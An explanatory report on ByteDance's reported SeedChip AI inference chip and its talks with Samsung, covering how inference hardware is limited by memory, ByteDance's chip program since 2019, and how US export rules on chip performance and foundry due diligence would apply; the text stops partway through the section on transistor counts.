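# ByteDance's SeedChip and the talks with Samsung to make it

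## How AI inference chips work and how they are made

According to a Reuters report of February 2026, the Chinese company ByteDance was developing an artificial-intelligence chip code-named SeedChip. Reuters' unnamed sources said that ByteDance was in talks for Samsung Electronics of South Korea to manufacture the chip and supply memory for it. ByteDance called the information inaccurate. The reported chip was an inference chip, which runs existing AI models rather than creating new ones. The way language models produce text explains why a company would want such a chip and why it would negotiate for memory and manufacturing together.

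ByteDance, a Beijing company founded in 2012, runs the video apps TikTok and Douyin, according to The Information's company profile *ByteDance*. Its chatbot, Doubao, had passed 200 million daily users by September 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). The models behind Doubao come from Seed, a research division that ByteDance set up in 2023 and that has laboratories in China, Singapore and the United States.

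### Prefill and decode

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, a supercomputer sets the weights by running text through the model and adjusting them over several weeks. Inference uses the weights to answer requests without changing them. Every reply from Doubao requires inference, and users expect it within seconds.

Models handle text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a prompt arrives, the processor has all of its tokens at once and can run them through the model together, in a phase called prefill. The processor uses each weight it fetches from memory for every token in the prompt, or 2,000 times for a 2,000-token prompt, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs.

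Decode, the phase that produces the answer, generates one token at a time because each new token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the processor must read the model's weights again, and if it is serving a single user, it uses each weight only once per read. It therefore does little arithmetic and spends nearly all its time fetching data. To avoid reprocessing the whole conversation at each step, the processor also stores intermediate results for every token so far in the key-value (KV) cache. Prefill builds this cache, and decode adds to it and reads it back for each new token.

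*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026), by the Google researchers Ma and Patterson, traces much of the inefficiency of current hardware to the split between prefill and decode. The inference versions of popular processors were historically scaled-down training systems, and prefill resembles training but decode does not. However, *SPAD* (2025), a study of specialized chips for each phase, found that prefill becomes more limited by memory when prompts are very short, because each weight is then reused little, and also when they are very long.

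### How memory limits speed

Nvidia's H200, an accelerator (a processor for the arithmetic of AI models) whose sale to China was in doubt when the SeedChip report appeared, gives convenient figures for an example. NVIDIA lists 141 gigabytes of memory, from which the processor can read 4.8 terabytes, or 4,800 gigabytes, a second. Suppose a model uses 20 billion parameters for each token and stores each parameter in one byte. The H200 then has to read 20 gigabytes to produce one token:

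4,800 GB per second ÷ 20 GB per token = 240 tokens per second

That is the most one user can get, before counting the KV cache or any other delay. The arithmetic takes far less time than reading the weights. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 40 billion operations. Nvidia's headline figure for 8-bit arithmetic is 3,958 trillion operations a second, but *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) points out that vendors usually calculate such figures by assuming that half the weights are zero and can be skipped. The realistic peak is half that, about 1,980 trillion. At that rate, the arithmetic for one token takes 0.02 milliseconds and reading the weights takes 4.2, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time.

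Engineers generalize this with the roofline model, which caps a processor's working speed at the lower of two ceilings:

attainable speed = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the peak arithmetic rate, B is the memory bandwidth, and I is the number of operations the task performs per byte it reads. At 8-bit precision, the H200 needs an I of about 410 to keep its arithmetic units fully busy, but decode for one user has an I of 2.

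Nvidia's H100 and H200 show the effect of changing B alone. According to Patel and Singh, the H200 has the same arithmetic capacity as the older H100, with more and faster memory. The H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, which in this example gives a ceiling of about 168 tokens a second. The H200's faster memory raises that to 240. Software can also raise the ceiling. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token.

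The larger remedy is to serve many users at once. The processor reads each weight once and applies it to everybody's next token, so 32 users cost little more reading than one. If weights were all it had to read, the H200 could go on adding users until it reached about 200, when arithmetic would finally become the limit. But users share only the weights. Each conversation has its own KV cache, whose size is

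2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

where the leading 2 is there because the cache holds both a "key" and a "value". For Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, Patel and Singh calculate 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for one of 128,000. Adding caches of that size to the example changes the result a good deal. (The ceilings below count only the time spent reading memory.)

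| Load on one H200 | Data read per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 user, cache ignored | 20 GB | 240 | 240 |
| 32 users, caches ignored | 20 GB | 240 | 7,680 |
| 32 users, 4,000 tokens each | 63 GB | 76 | about 2,440 |
| 1 user, 128,000 tokens | 63 GB | 76 | 76 |

Batching 32 people with short conversations still produces ten times the total output of serving one person. The gain is smaller than one would expect from the weights alone, though, and batching uses up memory. At around 90 such users the H200's memory is full, while its arithmetic units are still busy well under a tenth of the time. *LaMoSys3.5D* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which larger batches make better use of the processor but need more memory. How soon arithmetic becomes the bottleneck depends on the model, because some designs keep much smaller caches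 than others. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits of decode speed, found arithmetic to be the bottleneck in only a few cases, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 with many users and short conversations.

Memory capacity matters even more for a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. ByteDance's *Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025) is such a model, with 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any one token. All 200 billion must be kept in memory because the next token may use any of them, and at one byte each they exceed the capacity of a single H200. Different users' tokens also go to different experts, so a large batch reads far more per step than the 20 gigabytes used for one token. ByteDance has reportedly planned a model of 5 trillion parameters, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model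 team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026). At one byte each, its weights alone would fill 36 H200s.

This memory is called high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. A memory manufacturer stacks up to 16 thin memory chips and wires them together vertically, and several of these stacks sit beside the processor in the same package. The short distance allows 1,024 connections per stack, or 2,048 in HBM4, the generation that arrived in 2026. Ma and Patterson compare one HBM4 stack, which holds 48 gigabytes and delivers 1,638 gigabytes a second, with a standard server memory module, which holds 64 gigabytes and delivers 51 gigabytes a second. HBM is also expensive. By their figures, its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary memory got cheaper, and a shortage of HBM began in 2025. A company that cannot buy enough HBM generally cannot sell a processor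 that depends on it, however good the design.

Some designers have tried to do without HBM. The American company Groq put all of its chip's memory on the processor itself. This memory is extremely fast, but there is room for only 230 megabytes, so serving a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 576 chips. The AI200 from Qualcomm, the American maker of phone chips, instead carries 768 gigabytes of the kind of memory that phones use, which is cheaper and slower than HBM.

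### General GPUs and custom inference chips

The H200 is a graphics processing unit, or GPU, a type of processor that Nvidia first sold for drawing images and later adapted to AI. It is still a general-purpose chip, with 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists need for simulations, and 14 decoders for video and images. A chatbot works well with 8-bit or even 4-bit weights. An application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC, is a chip for one kind of work, often for one customer, so its designers can leave out whatever that work does not need.

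They can also drop features needed only for training. GPUs built for large-scale training carry costs and power demands that Meta considers unnecessary for inference, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta reveals four new MTIA chips built for AI inference*. Meta's own chips put the savings mainly into memory bandwidth, which doubled from 9.2 terabytes a second in the MTIA 400, for general AI work, to 18.4 in the MTIA 450, for inference. Meta raised 8-bit arithmetic speed by only a sixth and 4-bit arithmetic speed by three-quarters.

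Inference chips save power largely by moving data less. Fetching 64 bits from memory outside the chip takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules of energy, while an arithmetic operation on the chip takes a few picojoules, according to Patel and Singh. In Jalapeño, an inference chip that the American company OpenAI announced in June 2026, each group of processing cores has its own nearby slice of the HBM, which shortens the distance data travels.

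The financial benefit is harder to establish because most of the figures come from the companies that made the chips. Meta (2026) describes its chips as much more cost-efficient than general-purpose chips for its own workloads. Microsoft's *Maia 200* gives 30 percent better performance per dollar than the newest hardware already in the company's data centers, and Amazon reports a 30 to 40 percent improvement over comparable GPU services. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Blackwell-generation systems.

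Three outside analysts, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), examine that last figure in *OpenAI Jalapeño*. They watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory and were impressed, but thought Jalapeño should be compared with Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell that Nvidia was already starting to ship. Jalapeño still produced more tokens per unit of power than Rubin, but about the same number per dollar. Rubin used speculative decoding and Jalapeño did not, so Jalapeño's relative performance may improve. *OpenAI Jalapeño* also notes that part of any saving comes from paying a design partner's lower profit margin instead of Nvidia's, rather than from engineering.

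Custom chips are less flexible than GPUs, however. A GPU bought for inference can be switched to training or to a new type of model, whereas a custom chip is designed around a guess, made years earlier, about what models will look like. Custom chips also need their own software. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, has mature libraries and tools that most AI developers already use, and a newcomer has to build its own. Even AMD, an established GPU maker, has struggled with software. Its MI300X was rated at 1,307 trillion operations a second but reached about 620 in independent tests, which made it slower in practice than an H100 with a lower rating. Patel and Singh attribute the shortfall to immature software. OpenAI still has to write new low-level programs, called kernels, for each new family of models on Jalapeño, although its AI coding tools now do much of that work.

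Patel and Singh conclude that custom chips work best for workloads that are stable and very large. ByteDance's workload is certainly large. Its Doubao models were handling 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, more than ten times as many as a year before, according to the president of its cloud business, whom 凤凰网科技 quoted in *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). That is about two billion tokens a second. The same article cites a report that the Doubao app was bringing in less than one million yuan a day, so there was little revenue to offset the cost of inference.

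### From design to volume production

Few companies that design AI chips can make them. Foundries manufacture chips to other companies' designs, and the largest, TSMC of Taiwan, produces about 90 percent of the world's advanced chips, according to Taiwan News. A design partner often works between the customer and the foundry. The American chip company Broadcom, for example, helps customers such as Google tune their designs for manufacturing and supplies ready-made parts of the chip that move data on and off it quickly, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

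OpenAI's chip Jalapeño is a well-documented recent example. OpenAI's engineers chose the architecture, meaning how many arithmetic units the chip has, how they reach the memory and how chips talk to each other. Broadcom turned that architecture into a physical chip and provided the networking. The manufacturer Celestica contributed the circuit boards and racks. OpenAI (2026) says it took nine months to get from initial design to the end of this stage. Shan and colleagues count from the first hires in mid-2024 and get about 16 months. OpenAI believes its pace is a record, so other companies should expect to take longer.

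The design stage ends with tape-out, when the customer sends the finished design to the foundry for its first fabrication. Tape-out usually costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about half a year to produce a finished chip, TechNode (2025) reported, citing Reuters. The chip may not work, in which case the engineers have to find the fault, correct the design and repeat the process.

The foundry sends back a small number of samples. OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025, and by late August 2026 its engineers had been testing samples for about three months, which fits the usual wait for them. In this stage, called validation, engineers check that the chip runs at its intended speed and power, and get real models to run on it. They commonly find things worth changing. A revised version of Jalapeño was already in fabrication that August, with about 25 percent better performance per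 watt than the samples. Shan and colleagues say first-generation chips are generally not competitive at all, but they consider Jalapeño an exception.

In volume production, the foundry makes many copies of the processor on each silicon wafer, and a packaging plant joins the good ones to HBM from a memory supplier. Designers include spare processing units so that a chip with a few defective ones is still usable. According to Meta, its MTIA 300 combines one computing chip, two networking chips and several HBM stacks in a single package. Each package needs its full set of HBM stacks, so a shortage of memory or packaging capacity holds up finished processors, just as a shortage of wafers does.

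Output increases gradually. OpenAI was still qualifying Jalapeño for production in August 2026 and expected to have only a limited number of systems in place that year, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Shan and colleagues expect most of the chips on the current schedule to arrive at the end of 2027, two years after tape-out and more than three years after the first hires, even though the project moved unusually fast. Later generations can follow more quickly. Meta, which also works with Broadcom, plans a new chip roughly every six months, which it manages by building each one from modules it can upgrade separately, according to Techzine.

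## ByteDance's chip work from 2019 to 2025

ByteDance had worked on chips for years before Reuters reported on SeedChip, but sources disagree about when it began. The earliest date is 2019, when ByteDance started building its AI chip team, according to a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that TechNode summarizes in *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026). Shi Yunfeng, who was leading the team in 2026, had joined the company in 2018. A mid-2026 article by 鲍 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *字节跳动亮出算力底牌，自研CPU定档2027年量产，AI基础设施迎“自主可控”拐点*, dates the start of ByteDance's chip design as a whole to 2020. Work on AI chips is unlikely to have started before the wider program, so at least one of these dates is probably imprecise.

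Outsiders first noticed the work in 2021. Song's *ByteDance to design AI chips amid China's tech independence drive* cited a Chinese trade site's report that ByteDance had started developing AI chips for data centers, along with server chips based on technology from the British company Arm. Job advertisements showed that ByteDance had been recruiting chip engineers in Beijing and Shanghai for about a month. In July 2022 the business news site EqualOcean wrote that the chip team was more than a year old, which is consistent with the 2021 report. A September 2025 Reuters article by Potkin and Mo gives 2022 as the year ByteDance began hiring chip staff "in earnest", rather than the year the work started.

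This is consistent with a small group that formed around 2019 and grew quickly from 2021 or 2022. If LatePost is right, the AI chip team is four years older than Seed and did not start out working on chatbots.

### Four kinds of chip

In July 2022, Yang Zhenyuan, the ByteDance vice president in charge of its data centers and its cloud business, Volcano Engine, told a conference that the company was developing chips to process video and speed up inference, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Has Initiated at Least Four Chip Projects*. He said the chips were for ByteDance's own use and that the company had not developed general-purpose chips such as GPUs or central processing units (CPUs), which run a server's ordinary software. Five days later, LatePost reported that ByteDance had at least four chip projects and had already taped out an AI chip.

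That AI chip was for recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos and other items each user sees. The video processor was meant to compress and decompress the huge number of clips on TikTok and Douyin. A third chip, the data processing unit or DPU, handles networking, security and storage tasks to free a server's CPU for other work. Yang said 95 percent of ByteDance's business ran in its own data centers, so any saving in hardware or electricity would go to ByteDance rather than to a cloud provider.

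The fourth line, a server CPU, is harder to trace. The 2021 report mentioned Arm server chips, and lists of ByteDance's chip groups from 2022 also include "server chips". But Pandaily explains that these were mainly for video, and Yang had just ruled out CPUs. ByteDance was, however, exploring with suppliers how to use RISC-based chips in the cloud. RISC is a family of simplified processor designs that includes Arm's. By mid-2026, 鲍 listed the CPU as one of four established lines, alongside AI chips, video processors and DPUs.

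Pandaily called the 2022 team small compared with two Chinese rivals, Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, which had about 1,500 employees, and the phone maker Oppo's chip unit, Zeku, which had 2,000. ByteDance hired experienced people to catch up. Its new head of server chips had been a senior employee at Qualcomm, and others came from Arm and Huawei's chip company, HiSilicon, according to TechNode's *ByteDance is hiring engineers to develop chips* (2022). In June 2024 ByteDance was advertising hundreds of semiconductor jobs, including 15 for ASIC designers, and one source told Reuters, in a report carried by The Edge Malaysia, that it was poaching leading people from Chinese AI chip companies.

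By the end of 2025 the chip unit had about 1,000 employees, according to The American Bazaar, which cites the South China Morning Post. Chen's February 2026 DIGITIMES article, *ByteDance expands chip team to 1,000, advancing four major design lines*, gives a similar total. 鲍 adds that more than 500 of them worked on AI chips and about 200 on CPUs, which would make AI chips the largest part of the program by headcount.

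### The design ByteDance borrowed from Google

LatePost reported that ByteDance modeled its custom AI accelerator on Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), hoping to improve performance and reduce power use on its own AI workloads. Google had published the technical details of a TPU and measurements of its performance in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017).

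Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products. A TPU does this in a systolic array, a large square grid of simple units that each multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018) explains the procedure. The chip first loads one weight into each unit, where it stays. The inputs then move across the grid while the running totals move down it, one unit per tick of the chip's clock. Suppose a column of three units holds the weights 2, 5 and 1, and the inputs are 3, 4 and 6. The top unit multiplies 2 by 3 and passes 6 down. The middle unit multiplies 5 by 4, adds the 6 and passes 26 down. The bottom unit multiplies 1 by 6, adds the 26 and outputs 32. The next column does the same with its own weights, one tick behind.

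This saves power because each number travels only to the neighboring unit, and the chip does not have to store every intermediate total and fetch it again. The units also need little circuitry besides the multiplier and adder, so a systolic array can fit more of them into a given area than a GPU can, according to *AI, Native Supercomputing and The Revival of Moore's Law* (2017). Nvidia's GPUs do contain small matrix units that work in a similar way, according to *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019), but these units do not hold the weights in place.

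The main drawback is that a big grid takes time to fill and empty. A grid with N units on each side takes

2N + B clock cycles

to process a batch of B inputs, where one "input" is the whole list of numbers for, say, one token. With 256 units on each side, a single input takes 513 cycles and 1,000 inputs take 1,512. The units are therefore doing useful work about 0.2 percent of the time in the first case and 66 percent in the second. (Engineers can recover some of the lost time by starting the next multiplication before the last one has finished.) Such a chip suits prefill and large batches of users. It is a poor match for decode with only a few users. Nor does the grid shorten the wait for weights to arrive from memory, so a TPU-style chip for language models needs fast memory just as a GPU does.

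Recommendation was probably easier for it, because a company choosing videos for hundreds of millions of people has enough requests to fill each batch.

### The 2024 plan with Broadcom and TSMC

In June 2024 two sources told Reuters that ByteDance was developing an advanced AI processor with Broadcom. The chip was to be a 5-nanometer ASIC, made by TSMC, that complied with US export restrictions. ("5-nanometer" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology. Generations with smaller numbers are newer and fit more transistors in the same area.) The sources said the chip would cut ByteDance's costs and give it a stable supply of chips. One of them said design work was well along but tape-out had not started, and they did not expect TSMC to begin production that year.

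The project was unusual because no Chinese and American companies had publicly announced a joint chip project at 5 nanometers or below since the United States introduced its controls on advanced chips in 2022, according to The Edge Malaysia. ByteDance and Broadcom had been business partners since at least 2022, and ByteDance had bought Broadcom's switch chips, which direct traffic between servers.

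Bloomberg's account, which Fortune carried, was more cautious. Its source said that the companies had discussed a 5-nanometer chip but had not reached a deal. The source also said that Broadcom already supplied an older, 7-nanometer AI processor for ByteDance's data centers. That could be the AI chip that ByteDance had reportedly taped out by 2022, since two years is a reasonable time between tape-out and regular use, but this is a guess. It could equally be a chip in which ByteDance's own engineers had little part. Broadcom had also told investors in March 2024 that it would start shipping AI accelerators to a new, unnamed customer within months.

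The plan had grown by September. The Information, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported that ByteDance was designing two chips and wanted TSMC to be mass-producing them by 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance taps TSMC to make its own AI GPUs* said that one was for training and the other for inference, and that Broadcom was expected to help turn them into products. TrendForce's *ByteDance Reportedly Turns to TSMC on in-house AI Chips* noted that the chips were still in the design phase and the plan could change.

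TrendForce relayed an estimate that ByteDance could save billions of dollars by using its own chips instead of buying Nvidia's. ByteDance had reportedly ordered more than 200,000 of Nvidia's H20 accelerators in 2024 for over $2 billion, or roughly $10,000 each. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market in response to the US controls. It was slower, so customers needed more of them to get the same computing power.

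ByteDance and Broadcom had not answered Reuters' questions in June, but ByteDance did respond to the later reports. It said that they were untrue and that its chip projects were "in the early stage" and complied with trade rules, according to Feng's *ByteDance denies reported plan to make self-designed chips*. It said the projects were meant to reduce the cost of recommendations, advertising and other businesses. The statement confirms that ByteDance was designing chips, and the stated purpose matches what LatePost had reported in 2022. "Early stage" would fairly describe the new 5-nanometer designs, but it is harder to reconcile with an AI chip that had reportedly taped out two years before. It is also what one would expect a Chinese company to say if it needed an American design partner and a Taiwanese foundry and did not want to draw attention to either.

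A year later, no one had reported any chips from the plan. Potkin and Mo wrote in September 2025 that ByteDance was not using TSMC to manufacture chips at the time. They did not say whether it had dropped the two designs or only fallen behind. But a chip normally has to tape out by 2025 to enter mass production in 2026, so the original schedule was already in doubt.

### Singapore and the chips in use by the end of 2025

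Potkin and Mo reported that ByteDance's chip engineers, many of whom worked in Beijing or Shanghai, discovered that they belonged to a Singapore unit when ByteDance moved them into a new group on its internal messaging system. The change may have been a response to US rules that, since late 2023, had stopped companies based in mainland China from having TSMC make their most powerful AI chips. Reuters could not establish the unit's name or how many engineers it included. ByteDance did have a Singapore company called Picoheart, set up in December 2023, which bought 9.5 percent of Innostar, a Chinese memory chip maker, in 2024.

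The best documented of the chips ByteDance had finished by then are a DPU and a video processor, not AI accelerators. Lv (2023), in *ByteDance’s Cloud Computing Unit Volcano Engine Says It Won’t Develop Large AI*, reported that Volcano Engine had introduced its own DPU that April. The video processor followed in August. It could only encode and decode video, but did so faster than a general-purpose CPU, according to Lv (2023), in *ByteDance's Volcano Engine to Open Source Multimedia Processing Framework*.

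Reports conflict on whether ByteDance had launched its own AI chips. Two of Potkin and Mo's sources said that the chips it had released could handle inference but not training, which implies that some were in use. Potkin and Mo also wrote that ByteDance had launched fewer chips than Alibaba and Baidu. Yet in a February 2026 article, carried in Republic World's *ByteDance Steps Into AI Hardware* (2026), Reuters wrote that ByteDance had "yet to launch its own chip". Reuters most likely meant a publicly announced AI processor, because it went on to mention Alibaba's new Zhenwu chip and the chips that Baidu sells to other companies. 鲍 wrote in mid-2026 that early versions of ByteDance's AI chips were already in volume deployment, but gave no figure. ByteDance was probably using some of its own inference chips in 2025, but there is no sign that they replaced Nvidia's on a large scale.

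ByteDance was developing a more powerful chip. In December 2025 the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance had made progress on the tape-out of a processor that matched the H20 at a lower cost, according to The American Bazaar. "Matched" could refer to arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. The processor may well have been the TPU-style accelerator that LatePost says reached tape-out in 2026. ByteDance was also investing in HBM, both by developing its own and by buying stakes in start-ups.

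By then the chip unit was working closely with Seed, and language models had become a much larger workload than when the program started. Doubao was processing more than 50 trillion tokens a day in December 2025, up from 4 trillion a year earlier.

ByteDance had also begun using its own CPU, three years after Yang said it was not making any. *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU* (Chen, 2026) cites one person who said an early version had been running inside the company since late 2025. According to 鲍, it handled part of the work in ByteDance's data centers and did better than expected in tests. ByteDance still bought most of its server CPUs from Intel and AMD, and was planning a more advanced version of its own chip for 2027.

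## US export rules on chips made abroad for Chinese companies

A chip that Samsung made in South Korea for ByteDance could need a US export license even if it never entered the United States and contained no American parts, because Samsung would use American equipment and software to make it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022 and revised the limits several times. Whether Samsung could have made SeedChip without a license depends on the processor's speed and size, who designed it and where Samsung would have delivered the memory.

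### How US law applies to a Korean factory

BIS claims authority over some foreign goods through its foreign direct product rules. The one for AI chips, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, covers a chip made outside the United States if all of these are true:

- The chip is a direct product of certain US technology or software, or it comes from a plant with major equipment that is.
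- The chip is powerful enough to be on BIS's list of advanced computing items.
- The manufacturer knows that the chip is going to a destination that the rule covers.

Advanced chips easily meet the condition about technology. Manufacturers need US technology, software and tools to produce them, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Whether the rule applies therefore usually depends on a chip's performance. The rule does not cover a chip that is too slow for the list, but since 2025 the foundry has had to be able to show that the chip is too slow.

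The current text covers deliveries anywhere in the world. That wording dates from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a license worldwide for the most powerful chips. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements, and exporters began to ask whether the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licenses. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added to the confusion.

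On May 31, 2026, BIS stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that, since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced computing chips to any company headquartered in China, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, wherever the company itself is located. The same rule applies to Macau and the other countries in BIS's Country Group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes. In June, BIS confirmed in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* that the guidance also applies to products containing the most powerful chips, such as computers. Delivering the chips to ByteDance's Singapore unit or to a ByteDance data center in Korea would therefore not have changed whether Samsung needed a license.

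The rule can also apply to a chip's design. ByteDance would have to send Samsung a file for making the masks, the stencils used to print circuits onto a wafer. If ByteDance's engineers used US software to design a chip on the list, that file could come under US control before Samsung made anything.

Some of the other foreign direct product rules apply regardless of a chip's performance. One restricts sales to certain companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted organizations, and covers almost anything that a foreign plant makes for them with US tools. ByteDance was apparently not one of these companies in 2024, because it bought large numbers of Nvidia's H20 accelerators that year, and they would have needed a license to do so. Another rule applies when the manufacturer knows that its chips will go into a supercomputer in China. BIS defines a supercomputer by its speed at 32-bit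 and 64-bit arithmetic. An inference chip needs little of either, so ByteDance's designers could probably have avoided that rule.

### Total processing performance and performance density

BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform in a second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. Multiplying that speed by the bit length puts chips that work at different precisions on the same scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits has a TPP of 4,800, as does one that performs 600 trillion at 8 bits.

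If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses whichever gives the highest TPP. It does not count the extra speed that manufacturers advertise for skipping zeros. The H200, with a realistic peak of about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, has a TPP of about 15,800.

The other measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. The applicable area is the total area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies that have non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that advanced processes use. A limit on density covers chips that are modest individually but efficient enough to be worth buying in large numbers.

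BIS uses the two measures to define an upper band of restricted chips, which the regulations call 3A090.a, and a lower band, 3A090.b.

| TPP | Upper band | Lower band | Outside both bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any density | | |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | density of 5.92 or more | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | under 1.6 |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | density of 5.92 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | under 3.2 |
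| Under 1,600 | | | any density |

Below a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, the limits apply only to chips designed or marketed for data centers. An inference chip for Doubao would be a data center chip.

A chip that performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the speed usually given for Nvidia's H20, has a TPP of 148 × 16 = 2,368, so its band depends on the size of its die. If the die is 400 square millimeters or less, the chip's density is at least 5.92 and it falls in the upper band. If the die is between 400 and 740 square millimeters, the chip falls in the lower band. If the die is larger than 740 square millimeters, the density drops below 3.2 and the chip is outside both bands. A die that large is possible but not easy to make, since standard lithography machines can print one of at most about 858 square millimeters.

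A TPP of 2,368 is also just below 2,400, where the density limit drops from 3.2 to 1.6. To stay under that limit, a chip with a TPP of 2,400 would need more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon, which means two very large dies in one package.

A chip twice as fast has a TPP of 4,736, still below 4,800. It falls in the upper band if its dies total 800 square millimeters or less. To fall outside both bands, it would need more than 2,960 square millimeters, which takes at least four dies of the largest printable size. Few companies would pay for that much silicon for so little computing power, so in practice a chip of this speed needs a license.

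Neither formula includes memory bandwidth, which usually limits the speed of decode. Suppose the 148-trillion chip had the same memory as an H200 and could perform 296 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, which would leave its TPP unchanged. In the earlier example of a model with 20 billion active parameters, it would produce 240 tokens a second for one user, the same as the H200. Ignoring users' caches, it could serve about 30 users before arithmetic became the bottleneck, compared with about 200 for the H200. Prefill would run at less than a sixth of the H200's speed.

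However, a chip that stays within the published limits can still be restricted. BIS can notify a company directly that a particular foreign-made product needs a license, provided that one of the foreign direct product rules covers it. In April 2025, the US government restricted shipments of Nvidia's H20, even though the chip complied with the published limits. Intel also had to get a license to sell chips to Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Korea Times (2025).

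### The chances of getting a license

Samsung would have been unlikely to get a license for a chip in the upper band. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for the H200 and similar chips. BIS now considers applications case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. But this applies only to exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments to China from other countries, and for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere.

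Sending the chips through the United States would not have avoided the export restrictions. The new policy covers only products that were already on sale there in January 2026, and it limits shipments to China to half of what the manufacturer ships to American customers. Because a chip made only for ByteDance has no American customers, its limit would be zero.

The rules are slightly looser for the lower band. BIS allows an exception, called NAC, for data center chips in that band. The exporter notifies BIS in advance, and BIS decides whether to require a license. If it does, the presumption of denial applies.

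The rules were still changing at the end of 2026. In November BIS began requiring licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. That rule covers remote access rather than manufacturing. In early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

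### The 2025 rule for foundries

A foundry cannot easily tell how fast a customer's chip will be. The customer sends a design file, which is hard to translate into a performance figure, and the contract may forbid the foundry from analyzing it. The customer can also order dies that look harmless and have another company combine several of them in one package.

BIS had told foundries to watch for chips with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits too. It had also seen Chinese companies and others use intermediaries and shell companies to evade the controls.

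In January 2025 BIS therefore put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The rule covers logic chips from the 16/14-nanometer generation onward and any with non-planar transistors. Before a foundry or packaging company exports such a chip or transfers it within the same country, it must presume that the chip is in the upper band and meant for data centers. The customer's assurance that the chip is slower is not enough by itself to overcome that presumption.

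The manufacturer can overcome this presumption with a data sheet or other statement from a designer that BIS trusts, giving the chip's TPP and performance density. BIS named 33 approved designers, including Broadcom, Qualcomm, Nvidia and Taiwan's MediaTek. A company can also be an "authorized" designer if it is headquartered in Taiwan or one of a list of mostly allied countries, which includes South Korea. It must not have a parent company in China, and it must give the foundry information that the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.

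BIS originally planned to require authorized designers to apply for approved status starting in April 2026. They would lose their authorized status 180 days after applying. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) postponed the change to December 31, 2026.

ByteDance cannot become an approved or an authorized designer. BIS excludes companies headquartered in China because they could face "significant pressure to provide inaccurate information" to foundries. Samsung is on BIS's list of approved packaging companies, along with TSMC, Intel and about twenty others.

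Samsung can also overcome the presumption if an approved packaging company attests that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors, counting all the advanced logic dies together. A foundry can attest to this itself for chips that it packages outside China and the other restricted countries. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029.

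The simplest way to estimate the number is

approximated transistor count = transistor density of the process × die area

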